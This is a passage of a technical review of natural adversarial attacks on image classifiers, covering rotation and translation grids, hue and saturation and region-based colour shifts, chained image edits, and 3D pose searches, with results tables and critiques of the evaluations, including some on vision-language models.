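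On MNIST, combining rotations and translations caused many more errors than either change alone. Rotations on the grid caused errors on 29.0% of the digits and translations on 10.2%, so at most 39.2% failed under one or the other. The full grid caused errors on 74.0%. More than a third of the digits therefore failed only when the two changes were combined, and testing each change separately would have missed these failures.

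Bilinear interpolation may also cause errors, because blending neighbouring pixels slightly blurs the picture. On CIFAR-10, a shift of 1.5 pixels in both directions makes every new pixel the average of four old ones. But blur is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The ImageNet grid uses shifts of 0, 12 and 24 pixels, which should need no blending because they are whole numbers, and those shifts alone still lowered the network's accuracy by more than 15 points.

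### Scattered failures

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the rotation angles that fooled the ImageNet network for 50 random pictures. The network could misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and fail again further on, so the failures did not form a single block beyond some threshold angle.

A model can classify a picture correctly at 30 degrees and still get it wrong at 20, so checking only the ends of the range is not enough. Repeatedly halving the interval between a safe angle and a harmful one finds only one boundary, and a picture may have several. Random draws and grids avoid both problems because they don't assume that larger rotations are more harmful.

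Failures can also be rare within the attack space. Of the MNIST digits that the network originally got right, about 74% had at least one grid point that caused an error, but only about 10% had errors at a fifth or more of the grid points. Most of the vulnerable digits therefore had errors at fewer than 20% of the points, and some may have had an error at only one of the 775. In that case, ten random picks from the grid would find the bad point only about 1.3% of the time.

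Worst-of-10 left the MNIST network with 73.32% accuracy, compared with 26.02% under the grid search.

### Cropping and black borders

One objection is that the attack removes part of the picture. A shift of 3 pixels in both directions pushes about 18% of a CIFAR-10 picture out of the frame, and a rotation of 30 degrees cuts off about 15% at the corners. If the missing part contains a bird's head, the network's mistake is understandable. The black areas left behind might also cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on pictures with such borders.

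To test the first explanation, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas so that no rotation or shift could push any of it out of view. They trained new networks on these padded pictures and repeated the attack. The table compares the standard networks in the two settings.

| Setting | Unchanged | One random draw | Full grid | Shift grid | Rotation grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
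| CIFAR-10, normal frame | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.81% | 70.23% | 6.55% | 83.38% | 12.44% |
| ImageNet, normal frame | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 60.42% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.60% | 46.59% | 15.38% | 28.03% | 23.81% |

Cropping seems to matter for shifts on CIFAR-10, because accuracy under the shift grid was 17 points higher with the whole picture in view. But it can't explain the rest, since accuracy under the full grid was still only 6.55%, and rotations alone reduced accuracy more on the canvas than in the normal frame.

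On ImageNet, every attack did more damage on the canvas, possibly because the network learned to rely on the picture being in the middle of the black area. In support of this, an ImageNet network trained on the canvas without random crops kept 8.87% accuracy under the shift grid, compared with 28.03% for the one trained with crops.

The canvas does not rule out the second explanation, because a rotated picture on a black background has unusual slanted edges. Another test on CIFAR-10 therefore filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the nearby picture. Under one random draw, the standard network's accuracy was 66.42% with mirrored borders and 60.76% with black ones. Under the grid, it was 5.37% with mirrored borders and 8.08% with black ones. The 8.08% differs from the 2.80% in the main experiment, although the set-up was supposed to be the same. Black borders therefore cause some of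 the errors under random draws, but even without them a search finds a harmful transformation for nearly every picture.

The type of border matters more once a network has trained on rotated and shifted pictures. One network trained with black borders kept 59.87% accuracy under the grid with black borders, but only 40.55% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored borders kept 53.95% with mirrored borders and 41.46% with black ones. Some of what these networks learned was specific to the border, so a test that uses the same type of border as the training overstates their resistance to rotation itself.

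### Networks trained against pixel noise

By 2017, adversarial training was the leading defence against norm-bounded attacks. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against L∞-bounded pixel noise also protects a network from rotations and translations.

Training against norm-bounded attacks gave no general protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 6.02% accuracy under the full grid, compared with 2.80% for the standard network, but it did slightly worse than the standard network against rotations alone and shifts alone. On MNIST, such a network had only 1.20% accuracy under the full grid, compared with 26.02% for the standard network. Most of this drop came from a new weakness to shifts, as accuracy under the shift grid fell from 89.80% to 34.13%. Resistance to rotations alone hardly changed. The result is consistent with the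 bird-or-bicycle organisers' warm-up on digits, where a network trained against norm-bounded attacks scored 0% under the spatial grid.

Adversarial training did somewhat better against the smooth displacements of Xiao and colleagues. Their attack succeeded almost every time against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but 49.19% of the time against the same type of network trained against strong pixel noise. Two pixel attacks succeeded only 21.4% and 22.8% of the time against that defence. The comparison is loose because the displacement attack penalises uneven movement instead of setting a fixed limit, and such a penalty can't be converted into a limit on noise.

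An attacker can also combine pixel noise with rotations and translations. Engstrom and colleagues tested noise of various sizes with random transformations and with the full grid, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up. For example, if noise alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and rotation alone by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50. If the two attacks had relied on the same weakness in the same pictures, the combined loss would have been closer to the larger of the two. A defender who reports resistance to each attack separately therefore makes a model seem more resistant to the combination than it is.

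### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these experiments are now old. Much recent research on rotated pictures concerns vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. In the tests below, the researchers chose the changes in advance and did not search for the most harmful rotation or shift of each picture.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, varied the position, size, orientation and background of objects across 428,000 images and tested 21 models. In one task, the model had to name an object from 90 classes. When the object's orientation varied, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 29.8% of the time, and most of the other models were right less than 10% of the time. Models tended to do better when the object was near the edge of the picture than in the centre, the reverse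 of what the researchers expected.

These low scores don't show that rotation caused the errors. Qwen2-VL-7B, for instance, scored 6.7% under changes of orientation, 5.9% under changes of position and 6.7% under changes of background, which suggests that the task was hard for it in any form. The benchmark also has a robustness score, but it rewards consistency even when the answers are consistently wrong. One of its components is

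1 − the standard deviation of the model's performance across the variations,

which reaches its maximum for a model that fails every time. Phi3-Vision named 1.8% of the objects correctly under changes of orientation and received a robustness score of 100. Adversarial accuracy does not have this flaw, because a picture counts only if the model gets every version right.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) gives a clearer comparison with unchanged pictures. It tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and reported its main results for nine of them. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which involves more reasoning. Each picture was rotated by a fixed 5, 15 or 30 degrees, with one version per setting.

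Rotation did little harm in this test. For each model, Saxena and colleagues list the five most harmful of 42 types of change at each strength, and rotation never appears in the MMBench lists. It therefore did no more harm there than the fifth entry in each list, so a 5-degree rotation lowered no model's score by more than 2.8 points, and a 30-degree rotation lowered none by more than 12.7. Where rotation appears in the MMMU-Pro lists, it lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

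Other geometric changes lowered MMBench scores more. A vertical flip lowered them by 10.3 points on average, although it can also make text unreadable or change the right answer to a question about positions. Strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture with a random pattern of displacements, lowered scores by between 23 and 29 points. It resembles Xiao and colleagues' attack without the search for a harmful pattern, and at this strength it visibly warps the picture.

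The small losses under fixed rotations are a poor guide to what a search would find. On ImageNet in 2017, one random rotation and shift lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 13 points, while the worst of 775 for each picture lowered it by about 45. The "worst-case drop" that Saxena and colleagues report is the largest loss from a single setting applied to every picture. An attacker who could choose a different setting for each picture would do at least as well and probably much better.

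After a vertical flip, 12.4% of the MMBench answers changed from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. In the overall accuracy, the new correct answers partly offset the new errors. An attacker who could choose between the original and the flipped version of each picture would keep only the harmful flips and lower accuracy by the full 12.4 points. The same calculation over the three rotation angles would be a very small grid search and would need no further queries to the models.

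Mithila's master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation* (2026), provides weaker evidence. Mithila asked Google's Gemma-3 to describe a few photographs at several preset rotations. The model described an elderly man as an animal in one rotated photograph, and in another it described a different scene instead of a herder with horses. The model's settings removed randomness from its answers, so the rotation probably caused these errors, but so few photographs can't show how common such errors are.

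Several other tests measure whether a model can reason about rotation, which is a different skill from recognising a rotated object. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell how far a picture has been turned. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether they can tell if one written character is a rotated copy of another, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on unfamiliar scripts. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), models must predict how a piece of text they are shown would read after a turn of 180 degrees. Two Qwen models succeeded at most 2.05% of the time with any of five prompts. A model could fail all three tests and still name every rotated object correctly, so these results neither confirm nor rule out the weakness that Engstrom and colleagues found.

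## Colour shifts

A colour shift changes the colour of pixels without moving them. It doesn't crop the picture, add black borders or require interpolation, so these can't explain the damage it does, as they might for rotations. One or two numbers can describe a shift of the whole picture, so this kind of change suits random search well.

### Hue, saturation and value

Hosseini and Poovendran based their attack on a different description of colour from the usual red, green and blue. It also has three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 1:

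- Hue is the position on the colour wheel. It runs from red at 0 through orange, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and back to red at 1.
- Saturation is the strength of the colour. A pixel with saturation 0 is grey, white or black.
- Value is a rough measure of brightness.

If M is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue levels and m is the smallest, then

value = M and saturation = (M − m) / M.

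A black pixel has M = 0, and programs set its saturation to 0. The hue depends on which of the three levels is largest and on where the middle one lies between the other two.

Psychologists have found that people name new objects by their shape more than by their colour or texture. Hosseini and Poovendran reasoned that an image classifier should also recognise an object in unusual colours. They therefore changed hue and saturation but kept the value (brightness) of every pixel fixed to preserve the object's shape.

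However, value does not match perceived brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow looks much brighter. Moving the hue halfway round the wheel swaps the two, so a light object on a dark background can become a dark object on a light one while every pixel keeps its value.

### The hue and saturation attack

The attacker sets a maximum number of trials N and converts the picture to hue, saturation and value. The trials are numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to N − 1. Each one has six steps:

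1. Draw a hue shift δH uniformly from 0 to 1.
2. Draw a saturation shift δS uniformly from −i/N to i/N.
3. Add δH to the hue of every pixel. If the result is above 1, subtract 1, because the colour wheel is a circle.
4. Add δS to the saturation of every pixel. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
5. Keep the value of every pixel, convert the picture back to red, green and blue, and query the model.
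6. If the label differs from the model's label for the original picture, stop and return the new picture.

All pixels get the same two shifts. Separate random shifts for each pixel would cover the picture in visible noise.

A violet pixel with red 0.5, green 0.2 and blue 0.8 has a value of 0.8, a saturation of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75, and a hue of 0.75, halfway between blue and magenta. If the attacker draws δH = 0.5 and δS = −0.25, the hue becomes 1.25, which wraps round to 0.25, halfway between yellow and green. The saturation falls to 0.5.

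The value is still 0.8, so green, now the largest level, is 0.8. Blue, now the smallest, is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Red is halfway between them at 0.6, because the new hue is halfway between yellow and green. The violet pixel has turned a pale yellowish green. Its green level has risen by 0.6, about 19 times the typical L∞ limit of 8/255.

### Why the saturation range widens

Large saturation shifts make a picture grey or garish, and the widening range helps to avoid them. At trial i, the size of the shift is at most i/N and averages half of that. Suppose N = 1,000 and each trial has a 1% chance of fooling the model, whatever the saturation. The first error then comes after about 100 trials on average, and the average saturation shift in the picture that causes it is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the attacker drew from the full range of −1 to 1 at every trial.

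Finding the milder pictures can take many more queries. If a model fails only when the saturation drops by more than 0.8, one in ten draws from the full range succeeds, but the widening range doesn't include such a shift in the first 800 trials. The method also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest saturation shift that works, because it stops at the model's first error.

### Results on CIFAR-10

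Hosseini and Poovendran attacked VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, using N = 1,000. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, so the attack fooled it on about 94% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. At the first trial the saturation range is zero, so only the hue changes, and this single random shift changed the label of more than 14% of the pictures.

They also attacked a network that Madry and colleagues had trained against norm-bounded noise, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. This was partly a check on the attack, because converting a picture to another colour format might leave faint noise that fools an ordinary network. A network that resists faint noise should not fail for that reason, so the colours themselves are the likely cause.

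Targeted attacks on VGG16 succeeded only 35.4% of the time. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each picture, so the attack could reach about three of them on average. Hosseini and Poovendran attributed the lower success rate to the small attack space. Xiao and colleagues' targeted attack, which used 2,048 parameters instead of two, almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

### Single colour changes on newer models

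Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on the ImageNet validation set. They changed hue, saturation, contrast and brightness in separate tests, with one random draw per picture. The hue could move anywhere on the colour wheel, and they multiplied the saturation by a factor between 0.1 (nearly grey) and 1.9.

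The table shows results for five of the models. ResNet50 is a standard convolutional network. CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions, and ViT-MAE and DINOv2 on pictures without labels. The last four columns give each model's error rate after the change, counting only pictures it classified correctly before.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
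|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE | 52.3% | 33.6% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 30.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI's training data) | 59.6% | 27.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| ResNet50 | 80.0% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| DINOv2, smallest version | 80.9% | 7.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 86.7% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Among all 36 models, ViT-MAE had the highest error rate for hue changes and the largest DINOv2 model had the lowest. Saturation changes caused far fewer errors than hue changes in every model, which suggests that hue changes also cause most of the errors in Hosseini and Poovendran's attack. The comparison is imperfect because their attack can remove colour completely.

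These figures are the average adversarial fraction p over the pictures that each model originally got right, so they limit what repeated draws could achieve. If all pictures had the same p, ten random hue shifts would fool the largest DINOv2 model on 1 − 0.979^10, or 19%, of them. By Jensen's inequality, any variation in p between pictures lowers this, so the true success rate for ten draws lies between 2.1% and 19%. For ResNet50, the same calculation gives a range from 14.6% to 79%. Zimmerli and colleagues didn't run the repeated search, so it is unknown how much less effective the attack is against newer models than it was against older ones.

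### Recolouring by region

A uniform hue shift can turn a face green or the sky pink. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2020) tries to avoid such colours by treating parts of the picture differently. It uses a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 150 types of region, then singles out four categories that look odd in the wrong colour: people, vegetation, water and sky. The attack never recolours people, keeps the other three within a natural range, and can give the rest of the picture any colour.

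ColorFool uses the Lab colour space, which matches human perception more closely than hue, saturation and value do. L is lightness, which the attack doesn't change. The a channel runs from green at −128 to red at 127, and the b channel from blue at −128 to yellow at 127. For each region it recolours, the attack draws one random shift for a and one for b.

The permitted shifts depend on the colours already in the region. If the a values in a patch of grass run from −40 to −10, the attack may draw any shift from −88 to 10. A shift of −88 moves the patch to between −128 and −98, and a shift of 10 moves it to between −30 and 0, so the grass stays on the green side. The table shows the colours each type of region can reach with the full shift.

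| Region | a channel | b channel |
|---|---|---|
| People | no change | no change |
| Vegetation | green side (−128 to 0) | yellow side (0 to 127) |
| Water and sky | green side (−128 to 0) | blue side (−128 to 0) |
| Everything else | random shift of −127 to 128 | random shift of −127 to 128 |

In the paper's formula, all the unrestricted regions share one pair of shifts. A picture with vegetation, water, sky and other objects therefore has eight parameters, and a picture with none of the four special categories has two.

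At trial n of at most N, ColorFool multiplies the shifts by n/N, so early trials change the colours only slightly. It stops at the first error. The paper doesn't give the value of N, but its plot of trial counts runs to 1,000. Hosseini and Poovendran similarly limited saturation shifts in early trials but let the hue change fully from the start.

Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with a version without region rules and with their own implementation of the hue and saturation attack. The table gives the success rates against ResNet50 networks on 3,000 pictures of scenes, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and 3,000 ImageNet pictures. The last column is the average score from NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality. The unchanged ImageNet pictures scored 5.23.

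| Attack | Scenes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Quality score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 93.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without region rules | 96.3% | 95.6% | 94.8% | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 95.9% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 5.24 |

The region rules lowered the success rate by only about three points on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the version with rules did slightly better than the version without them. Most pictures evidently contain enough other material to recolour, though a close-up of a face would leave the attack almost nothing to change.

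The benefit of the region rules is harder to establish. ColorFool scores higher for image quality than the hue and saturation attack on ImageNet, but the version without region rules scored equally well, so the rules can't explain the improvement. The fixed lightness or the gradual increase in the shifts might explain it. The score is also a poor test of natural colours, since ColorFool's pictures scored slightly higher than the originals. The main evidence for the rules is therefore a few example pictures, in which skin and sky look normal with the rules and strange without them.

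The rules are meant to make the change less noticeable, which is a stricter aim than keeping the object recognisable. A blue banana, for example, is still clearly a banana, but its colour looks wrong. Colour attacks have often missed this stricter aim. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study with 346 participants, that pictures from three colour attacks did not pass as unmodified.

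Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran ColorFool 500 times on each of 13 ImageNet pictures. Most runs on the same picture ended with the same wrong label, even though the shifts were random. This fits the low success rate of targeted colour attacks on CIFAR-10, because if most colour changes to a picture lead to one wrong label, few lead to any other label an attacker might choose.

Pictures that fooled one network sometimes fooled another. ColorFool pictures made against ResNet50 on ImageNet fooled the older AlexNet 59.2% of the time, compared with at most 17.6% for the four norm-bounded attacks in the study. Pictures made against AlexNet fooled ResNet18 only 14.7% of the time and ResNet50 11.4%. This may be partly because the search stops early against a weak network, while the colour shifts are still small.

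### One chain of edits for a whole dataset

Volpi and Murino looked for a single sequence of edits that harms a model across many pictures. Most of the edits change colour or contrast, and each has a fixed set of strengths:

- sharpness, brightness, contrast, colour strength and automatic contrast, with 20 strengths each;
- adding or subtracting a constant from the red, green or blue level, with 30 strengths for each colour;
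- solarising, which inverts all pixel levels above a threshold, with 20 thresholds;
- conversion to greyscale, with only one setting.

These add up to the 211 options per step in the digit experiments. A chain can repeat edits, and their order can matter. For instance, adding red to a picture and then converting it to greyscale gives a lighter grey picture, while the reverse order leaves a red tint.

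They later left solarising out of the other experiments and used chains of up to five steps. The table shows the lowest accuracy each search found, with the approximate number of chains it evaluated in brackets. The street scenes come from CamVid. The model labels every pixel in these scenes, and accuracy is the share of pixels it labels correctly. The face detector is a widely used software package.

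| Task | Steps | Unchanged | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% (10,000) | 12.2% (6 runs of 1,000) |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% (1,000) | 56.5% (3 runs of 1,000) |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% (500) | 31.1% (3 runs of 500) |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% (15,000) | 70.5% (6 runs of 1,000) |
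| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% (15,000) | 17.4% (6 runs of 1,000) |

The genetic algorithm described earlier did better than random search on every task. It had about three times as many evaluations as random search on CIFAR-10 and CamVid, so only the digit and face experiments show that it needed fewer.

Adding two steps to each chain lowered the face detector's accuracy by a further 27 points with the same 15,000 random evaluations, even though the number of possible chains rose from about 7 million to 254 billion. The larger space was far too big to cover, but it also contained many more harmful chains. Some of these may have damaged the pictures, as Volpi and Murino observed that the detector tended to fail when features such as the nose were faint or no longer visible.

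The same concern applies to the digits, which are white strokes on a black background. Solarising them with a threshold of 10, on the scale from 0 to 255, turns the strokes black and leaves the background black, so only a grey outline remains. This can't fully explain the low accuracy, since about a quarter of random chains include solarising but fewer than 0.1% come close to the worst results. Still, the 16.0% on digits is weaker evidence than the 72.4% on CIFAR-10, where the search had no solarising, that the model fails where people would not.

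### Why the hue and saturation attack fails on digits

Volpi and Murino also ran Hosseini and Poovendran's code on their digit networks. Accuracy was still 97.9% under the attack, which had reduced VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.7%.

The digits contain only black, white and grey pixels, all with a saturation of 0. Changing the hue of such a pixel has no effect. Lowering its saturation has no effect either, because the attack replaces negative results with 0. Only a positive saturation shift changes the picture, so about half of all trials send the network the original digit again.

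A positive shift tints the digit evenly. The background stays black because its value is 0, and each pixel of the stroke keeps its full level in at least one of red, green and blue. The network therefore receives the same shape on the same background, with strong contrast in at least one colour. Reversing the brightness to make the digits black on white cut accuracy to 43.6%. The networks were sensitive to changes in brightness, but the hue and saturation attack can barely change the brightness of these pictures.

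### Shared edits in 2026

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search on Jev, a model that answers questions about pictures with a probability, a choice, a score or a box around an object. The search keeps promising settings, alters or combines them, and also tries settings far from any tested before. The edits were rotations, changes of perspective, misleading text and markings, not hue shifts.

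Zeng and colleagues searched for settings that worked across a set of training pictures, then applied them to new pictures without further search. On average, the shared edits turned 33.15% of Jev's correct answers into wrong ones. Volpi and Murino had measured the effect of their edits on the same pictures that guided their search, so testing on new pictures better shows whether a shared edit exposes a general weakness. Zeng and colleagues also excluded edits that changed the correct answer or made it ambiguous, and checked a sample of the successful attacks.

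### Combining colour and spatial changes

An attacker can also sample a colour shift and a rotation together. Suppose a model fails on a picture only when the angle falls within a certain tenth of its range and the hue shift within a certain fifth of the colour wheel. A search over angles alone or hues alone finds nothing, but a joint search succeeds on one draw in 50. If the model instead fails for a fifth of all hues whatever the angle, the joint search succeeds on one draw in five, the same rate as a search over hues alone.

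Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, studied a much larger combined space. Their colour change replaces the red, green and blue levels p of a pixel with

p' = Ap + b,

where A is a grid of nine numbers and b is a list of three. This covers brightness, contrast and any mixing of the three colours. To allow more variety, they sorted the pixels into groups by colour and gave each group its own 12 numbers. With 16 groups and the six parameters of an affine transformation, the attack has 198 parameters. If every pixel formed its own group, the colour change would amount to ordinary pixel noise.

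Their attack starts from a simple spatial change, which an attacker could choose by hand, by random search or with the gradient. It then follows the gradient to find small colour and affine changes that together produce a chosen wrong label. The experiments started from the unchanged picture, its mirror image or a quarter turn, so the results don't measure how well random search would work.

They do show how the two kinds of change interact. Chen and colleagues measured how similar the altered pictures were to the originals using the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical pictures.

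| Test set | Colour only | Affine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.941 | 0.637 | 0.965 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.842 | 0.576 | 0.862 |

The combined attack kept the pictures most similar to the originals, but only slightly more so than the colour attack. The low scores for affine changes partly reflect the index, which compares pixels at the same position and so penalises even harmless movement. On CIFAR-10, the combined attack needed half as much colour change as the colour attack and about a thirtieth as much affine change as the affine attack. On house numbers, it also needed less affine change, but about a fifth more colour change.

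*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes a more recent attack that combines changes described in words. In each round, a language model proposed three edits: one to the background, one to the weather and one to the material or colour of surfaces. An image generator carried out each instruction. The search then combined instructions whenever doing so brought the classifier closer to an error, using at most 100 queries per picture. The language model also rejected results that looked implausible or changed the main object.

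This attack had a higher success rate than four earlier query-based attacks on all eight ImageNet classifiers in the comparison. But it bases each instruction on the results of earlier ones instead of sampling a few numbers from fixed ranges, so the formula for independent draws doesn't apply.

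## Poses of three-dimensional objects

An attacker can show a bus from behind or underneath by using a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a three-dimensional model. Rotating a photograph only turns the flat picture and can't reveal another side of the object. Six numbers fix the object's pose, three for orientation and three for position, so random search can try poses the same way it tries hue shifts.

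### From six numbers to a picture

A three-dimensional model is usually a mesh of thousands of small triangles, with an image wrapped around them to give the surface its colours. The three angles are yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tilting the nose up or down) and roll (tipping sideways). If v is the corner of a triangle, measured from the centre of the object, the renderer moves it to

v' = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + t,

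where each R is a 3×3 grid of numbers that carries out one rotation, and t = (x, y, z) is the new position of the object's centre. Every corner gets the same rotation and shift, so the object keeps its shape.

The renderer then projects the corners onto a flat picture. A point's distance from the middle of the picture is proportional to its sideways offset divided by its distance from the camera. For example, a point that appears halfway between the middle and the edge at 5 units away appears a quarter of the way out at 10 units if its sideways offset stays the same. Finally, the renderer finds the nearest triangle at each pixel and works out the pixel's colour from the surface image and the lighting.

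### Random poses of 30 objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30: 20 vehicles and 10 other objects, including a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. Inception-v3 recognised these objects in 83.2% of ordinary upright views, so the rendering itself did not cause many errors.

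Each angle could take any value in a full turn. Depth, the position along the camera's line of sight, varied over 28 units, and the horizontal and vertical positions could take any values that kept the object's centre in the frame. The background was plain grey, so it gave no clue to what the object was. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues drew a million poses under each of three lighting settings (bright, medium and dark).

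The network classified the median object correctly in 3.09% of poses. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. For the median object, the adversarial fraction p was therefore about 0.97, so a single random draw nearly always caused a misclassification. Even for the umbrella, at least one of five draws would succeed 97% of the time.

Lighting made little difference to this result, since the network failed in the great majority of poses under every setting. For the median object, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst lighting was 2.29 percentage points, which is large relative to an accuracy of 3.09%.

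The errors were also varied, with random poses of the 30 objects producing 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The network made many of these errors with low confidence, though. It typically gave its chosen label a probability of 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right.

### Changing one number at a time

To find out which parameters matter most, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object. They resampled one parameter 100 times while holding the other five fixed. The table gives the failure rate for the median object and the typical size of the smallest change that caused an error.

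| Parameter | Failure rate | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

Changes in depth, pitch and roll were the most effective. Changes in yaw were somewhat less effective, perhaps because training photographs show vehicles from the front, side and back but rarely upside down. The last column gives medians, which means that many starting poses were misclassified after a smaller change and many others were still classified correctly after a larger one.

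### Poses that fool other models

Alcorn and colleagues then tested two other ImageNet classifiers on 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

AlexNet's high rate mostly reflects how badly it does on random poses. In a separate test on the same 30 objects, it misclassified 99.67% of random poses for the median object, and those poses were not selected using Inception-v3. The specific wrong labels are better evidence of a shared weakness. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 for 10.1% of the poses, and ResNet-50 did so for 27.7%, both far above chance with 1,000 labels.

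YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in a picture, provides a clearer comparison. It was trained on a different set of photographs, and 13 of the 30 objects belonged to classes that it detected well. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but on only 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence.

### Searching by depth first

Depth strongly affected the network's answers, and most correct classifications occurred close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues used this knowledge in a depth-constrained random search, which they applied to targeted attacks:

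1. Choose 30 evenly spaced depths across the range.
2. At each depth, draw the other five parameters at random ten times, and record the highest probability that the network gives to the chosen wrong label.
3. Take the two depths with the highest recorded probabilities.
4. Continue the random search with the depth restricted to the range between them.

The first two steps use 300 queries, but they can save many more. Suppose the chosen label appears in only one of the 29 gaps between neighbouring depths, and in 5% of the poses there. Then p over the whole attack space is 0.05/29, or about 0.17%, and a 95% chance of success takes roughly 1,740 draws. If the first 300 queries identify the right gap, another 59 draws are enough for the same chance.

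The saving depends on what the first stage finds. At a depth where 5% of poses succeed, ten draws will all fail about 60% of the time, although near misses can still raise the recorded probability and indicate the right depth. If the two best depths are at opposite ends of the range, the restriction removes almost none of it. The method is pointless for an untargeted attack on these objects because the first draw usually works.

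When the targets were wrong labels that the classifier often gave each object, the depth-constrained search had a median success rate of 78%, compared with 92% for a method that estimated the gradient. Alcorn and colleagues did not run plain random search on the same targets, so we don't know how much restricting the depth helped.

### Tiny, cropped and unfamiliar views

A critic could object that many random poses are unfair. In a set-up that Alcorn and colleagues matched closely to the main one, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera. With distances drawn uniformly, the object is more than 16 units away in half of the poses, and looks at most an eighth as wide as it does at 2 units. Up to about half of the object could also be out of view, since only its centre had to stay in the frame.

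Size and cropping can't explain all the errors. The one-parameter tests started from poses that the network recognised. Redrawing an angle caused errors 69% to 83% of the time, even though it left the object's distance and centre unchanged. Confident errors were also spread fairly evenly over all depths, including those near the camera.

A further test used balls, which look much the same from every side. With the same random search, Inception-v3 made errors on only 4% to 5% of the poses of three footballs. It therefore classified objects correctly at most distances and positions when rotation barely changed their appearance, though the pattern on a football is unusually distinctive. Error rates for a volleyball and a table-tennis ball were 47% and 48%, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

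Alcorn and colleagues also checked their results against real photographs. They collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each type of object, and rendered their 3D models in matching poses. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the network misclassified 98.3% of the renders too. Where the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the network classified about 45% of the renders correctly, so something other than the pose probably caused many of the errors on those photographs. They also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles, and the network misclassified some frames of each.

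These checks show that harmful poses occur outside the renderer. Nobody asked people to label the random poses, so we don't know what share of them people could recognise. Alcorn and colleagues themselves called classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed task". The 97% figure is therefore best read as the network's error rate over a very wide range of poses, some of which people may also fail to recognise.

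People recognize objects in at least some unusual poses better than networks do. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) asked people and five vision networks to choose between two names for each object. With unlimited viewing time, people clearly outperformed the networks.

### Training on the same range of viewpoints

Another explanation is that the networks had never seen such poses. Alcorn and colleagues looked up the training pictures closest to a sample of their misclassified renders and found none in a similar pose. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, removed this difference between training and test poses by using the same range of viewpoints for both.

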